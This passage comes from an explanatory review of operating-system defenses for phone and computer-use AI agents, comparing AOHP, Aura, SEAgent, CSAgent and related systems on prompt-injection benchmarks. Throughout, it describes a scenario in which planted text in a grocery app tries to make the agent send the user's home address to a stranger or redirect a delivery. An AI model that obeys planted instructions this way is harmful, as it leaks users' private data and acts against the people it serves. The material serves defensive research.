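5. If the planted text misleads the agent, it starts a message to the stranger, but it can't type an address it has never seen. If it sends the placeholder, the stranger gets a meaningless code. To send the real address, it has to ask the executor, which can see that a home address from the grocery app is about to go to a stranger's number. AOHP then blocks the transfer or asks the user.

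An approval request with the details that Zhao and colleagues want might read, "Send your home address from the grocery app to this number, so that the courier can find you?" The operating system can verify the source and destination itself. The purpose is less reliable because it presumably comes from the agent, which may give a false but convincing one if it has been misled. Some users would probably say yes, as some people did to harmful requests in Hossain and colleagues' experiment.

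Still, AOHP is a big improvement on Computer Control because it stops the address at the fifth step, however badly the stranger has misled the model. Computer Control relies on Gemini to ask before it sends the message.

### How much the AOHP tests show

Zhao and colleagues tested AOHP by running the same open-source agent, OpenClaw, on ordinary Android and on AOHP. The 30 tasks used real apps and included editing a photo, waiting for a text message and combining information from several apps. The average completion rate, which included partial credit for unfinished tasks, rose from 54.44% on ordinary Android to 75.56% on AOHP, and the number of fully solved tasks rose from 13 to 20.

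On the 11 tasks that the agent solved on both systems, AOHP also cut the text the model had to process by 51.55% and the total time from about 34 minutes to 19.

Most of these gains probably came from better interfaces rather than from protecting private data. AOHP gives the agent a structured description of the screen, keeps notifications that would otherwise disappear, and lets the agent handle files directly. The researchers wrote the tasks themselves to test the abilities AOHP was built to support. They don't report how often the agent had to stop for approval, which matters a lot to anyone who wants it to work unattended.

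The evidence on security is much thinner. It consists of case studies with a single payment app, which the researchers built for the purpose and in which they labelled the private fields. AOHP passed all five checks:

- It hid account and card details from the agent.
- It left ordinary buttons and files alone.
- It asked for consent before payments.
- It refused requests outside the app's declared policy.
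- It removed private details from notifications about transactions.

These checks show that the mechanism can work when the labels are right. None of them involved planted text or an app without labels.

### Aura's separate agent for each app

AOHP still lets one agent work across all the user's apps. Aura, designed by Zou and colleagues, who tested the Doubao phone, divides the work between agents. A *System Agent* interprets the user's request and makes a plan but can't operate other companies' apps. Each app has its own *App Agent*, which runs in a sandbox and receives only the details it needs. An *Agent Kernel*, protected by the phone's hardware, passes messages between the agents and decides which permissions each one gets.

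In the sample task, the grocery app's agent would place the order and report the delivery time, and the messaging app's agent would send that time to the flatmate. The planted text could mislead the grocery agent, but that agent couldn't send a text message itself and would need the kernel to allow its request.

Every agent has an identity card, signed by a registry that phone makers help run. The card sets a limit, *S*ₘₐₓ, on the permissions the agent can ever have. The kernel refuses any step unless the permissions it requires, *P*, are within that limit (*P* ⊆ *S*ₘₐₓ). A calculator's agent therefore can't access the user's contacts, even if the user would agree. Within the limit, the kernel grants permissions as each step needs them and asks the user about new ones.

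The card also lists the internet domains that an App Agent may contact. Android has no such restriction. With Aura's list, a misled grocery agent couldn't upload the address to the stranger's server.

AOHP uses taints to control where private data goes, whereas Aura uses them to mark data from apps, websites and the clipboard as untrusted and to control what that data can influence. If untrusted data would supply a detail of a critical action, such as a payment, the user has to approve the action first. The attack in the sample task succeeds only if the stranger's text influences the agent and the private address gets out.

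As a last check, a language model called the *validator* compares each critical action with the user's request and the steps so far. If the action seems risky or ambiguous, the kernel asks the user.

Zou and colleagues compared Aura with two versions of the Doubao assistant on 80 tasks from MobileSafetyBench. Aura completed 33 of the 35 low-risk tasks, and the Doubao versions completed 26 and 27. Aura carried out the harmful instruction in 2 of the 45 high-risk tasks, and the Doubao versions did so in 19 and 18. Aura averaged about 69 seconds per low-risk task, and the Doubao versions averaged 441 and 513.

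This comparison favors Aura, which ran on a simulated phone whose apps offered ready-made functions. Doubao had to work through real screens, which probably explains most of the difference in speed. Only 10 of the high-risk tasks contained planted instructions, and Doubao resisted all of them. Aura's advantage came from the other 35, where it was better at, for example, refusing to endorse hate speech or leaving a passcode out of a forwarded note. The results therefore provide little evidence about whether the kernel would stop a determined outside attacker.

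*AgenticOS* (2026) proposes a conceptual design with even stricter separation, in which agents cannot directly access files or the network and can only request actions declared in advance.

### Rules about paths and rules about purposes

Ji and colleagues leave the agent mostly unchanged and surround it with a system of rules called SEAgent. It uses *mandatory access control*, in which the system enforces rules the agent can't change, as SELinux does for Android apps. SEAgent draws a graph of each task, with an arrow for every flow of data between the agent and a tool such as a search engine or an email program. Before the agent uses another tool, SEAgent checks the graph against its rules.

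Each rule specifies what to do, which path of data it applies to, and which labels the tools on that path must have. One of the rules can be paraphrased like this:

- **Goal:** deny.
- **Path:** from tool A, through any steps, to tool B.
- **Rule:** A returns unchecked material from outside, and B changes or runs something of moderate or high sensitivity.

A goal can also be "allow" or "ask". Ji and colleagues wrote four rules for their tests and say users can add more. They want developers to label the tools, but in the tests a language model proposed the labels and people corrected them. SEAgent allows anything that matches no rule, so a missing rule or a wrong label may let an attack through without warning.

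In the sample task, the rule above would probably block the message to the stranger, but it would also block the message to the flatmate, because the delivery time comes from the same app as the planted text. Changing the goal to "ask" would let the user approve the flatmate's message. But the user could also choose "Always allow this pattern", and the pattern is a path from one tool to another. A user who chose it to send the delivery time might also be allowing the address to be sent the same way later.

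In *Secure and Efficient Access Control Framework for Computer-Use Agents via Context Space*, Gong, Li and colleagues (2025) make access rules depend on what the user is trying to do. Their system, CSAgent, lists the likely purposes of each sensitive function in an app and sets conditions for each purpose. If the user wants to clean up temporary files, the agent may delete only files that are in a temporary folder and old enough. If the user wants to remove a particular file, the request must mention it.

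App developers and system administrators write these rules in advance with the help of a language model, so the same rules apply to everyone who uses an app. When a task begins, another model infers its purpose from the user's request, so planted text that the agent reads later is unlikely to change which rules apply. If an action fails a check, CSAgent can prompt the user or report the problem to the agent.

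Requiring the user to have named the recipient would suit the sample task well, because it would allow the message to the flatmate and block the one to the stranger. It would also block an invitation to "the same people as last time" until the user confirmed the names.

The table compares the test results for the two systems. Where a cell has two figures, the first is for an unprotected agent.

| Result | SEAgent | CSAgent |
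|---|---|---|
| Successful attacks in AgentDojo | 39.14%, then 0% | 47.18%, then 1.97% |
| User's own task completed during those attacks | Not reported | 53.75%, then 35.48% |
| Ordinary tasks | About level on another test set, API-Bank | 9.33% lower on average across three test sets |
| Extra time | 3 to 6 milliseconds for checking rules | 6.83% on average, 48.46% in AgentDojo |

SEAgent had a perfect score against attacks, but it may also block many legitimate actions. Ji and colleagues measured ordinary performance on API-Bank, where SEAgent wrongly blocked only two tasks, both after the agent had looked something up on Wikipedia. Many correct actions in AgentDojo use details that the agent can get only from what it reads, and SEAgent's rules would probably block many of these actions too.

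In the Slack part of AgentDojo, CSAgent stopped every attack, but the share of user tasks completed fell from 64.76% to 18.10%. The researchers ended a task as soon as it failed a check, so a system that asked the user instead would complete more tasks. They also treated local sources such as calendars as trusted, although strangers can put text in calendar invitations.

In a test on phone apps, CSAgent let through only 1.21% of unsafe actions. The test used user requests paired with actions that didn't fit them, rather than attacks on a working agent. A real attacker would choose an action that seems to fit the request.

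### Apps that label nothing

AOHP works best when developers label private fields, but few of today's apps do this for agents. Without labels, AOHP uses cautious rules to spot data that looks private. Zhao and colleagues didn't measure how well these rules work, but related studies suggest that private data is difficult to spot.

Apps don't always show an address in the same form. Yuan and Li (2026), in *PrivacyGuard*, give the example of "350 5th Avenue, Apt. 24B, New York, NY", which a later screen might split into "5th Ave." in one box and "Apt. 24B" in another. A system that looks for exact copies may miss the pieces or treat them as unrelated. PrivacyGuard links the pieces to a single placeholder and lets the agent request just one part of the address, such as the city.

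Yuan and Li report two sets of results on 30 Android tasks that needed private data. Agents completed 8 tasks with exact copies and 17 with PrivacyGuard in the first set, and 7 and 20 in the second, so at least a third of the tasks still failed with PrivacyGuard. PrivacyGuard leaked 34% to 83% less private data than the closest earlier system, depending on the test, but it still leaked some. It doesn't control who may receive an address, so AOHP's rules would have to do that.

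In *CAPED*, Shen, Xu and colleagues (2026) try to hide everything on the screen that the task doesn't need, including other people's photos and message previews. In their privacy test, a weighted score for leaked information fell from 0.766 to 0.268. But on a broader set of 116 tasks, the number completed fell from 77 to 64. *GUIGuard-Bench* (2026) likewise found that hiding private content made agents less successful, even when they could still see the private data their task required.

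It is also unclear how a phone should treat an app it doesn't recognise. CAPED treats unfamiliar screens as public, which keeps the agent useful but may show the agent everything in a new banking app. More cautious rules would protect the bank balance but might hide buttons the agent needs.

Other designs avoid guesswork by requiring more work from developers. Aura needs an App Agent for every app, and CSAgent's tools need an app's source code to write rules for what happens on its screen. Developers who have blocked assistants may not want to help them. But a bank or a shop might be more willing to add labels that limit what an assistant can see than to agree to another request to open up its app's functions.

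### Questions that users can answer

Zhao and colleagues say that approvals still need to be easier to understand without interrupting people too often. Aura would probably have the same problem, since nearly everything an assistant learns from an app counts as untrusted. Even the delivery time might need approval before the assistant could include it in a message to the flatmate.

Zou and colleagues suggest an optional mode to reduce delays. After the validator has approved one type of action, later actions of that type run immediately while the validator checks them in the background. This makes sense for looking up contacts but is a poor fit for messages, because the validator's warning could come after the home address has already been sent to a stranger.

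CSAgent spares users most of these decisions by having developers write the rules. The Android apps in its tests had about 150 policies each, far more than most users would read. But a shopping app's developer could write rules that block price comparisons and call them a security measure, so someone else would need to review the rules.

Gong and colleagues want to improve the rules over time by collecting records of failed checks and asking users whether an action should have gone ahead. These records include the user's instructions, which may be private. Users could opt out, as they can with crash reports.

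### Speed and battery

The rules take very little time to check, but features around them can add longer delays and reduce accuracy. SEAgent has an optional memory system that selects which parts of earlier conversations the agent sees. On API-Bank, it increased the average time for one-tool tasks from 1.83 to 5.79 seconds and reduced accuracy on two-tool tasks from 74.39% to 50.00%, though it did slightly better than the unprotected agent on other tasks.

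For agents that work through the screen, the extra time matters less because reading each screen is already slow. CSAgent made Android tasks take less than 5% longer. AOHP and Aura may save time overall, since structured data is faster to process than a series of screenshots.

Battery use is much less certain, because there seem to be no published measurements of it for any of these four designs. Zhao and colleagues still have to deal with heat and memory limits when AOHP runs apps in the background, and Aura's simulated phone had no battery. Systems in which the phone itself searches every screenshot for private data would probably use the most power. However, Yuan and Li ran PrivacyGuard on a Xiaomi phone, which shows that such processing is feasible.

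### Harm without a leak

AOHP's placeholders protect the user's address, but the planted text could instead contain an instruction to have the groceries delivered to the stranger. No private data would leave the phone. AOHP would still require the user to confirm the purchase, but this helps only if the user notices the new address.

Aura's validator is the most flexible protection against this kind of attack because it can check whether a new delivery address fits the request. But it is also a language model and makes mistakes. In one of the two low-risk tasks that Aura failed, the validator blocked a harmless action. Ji and colleagues leave such decisions to fixed rules because an attacker may be able to mislead a model used for protection.

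Hiding data from the central agent can also make harmful actions harder to catch. Zou and colleagues call this "contextual blindness". Aura's System Agent may approve a request to comment on a post that contains hate speech, because only the App Agent has access to the post's content. Aura therefore depends on the company behind each app to refuse such requests.

An agent can also do harm without an attacker or a leak, for example by ordering forty litres of milk. A developer could write a rule for CSAgent that compares the quantity with last week's order. Without such a rule, the user would have to notice the mistake when confirming the purchase.
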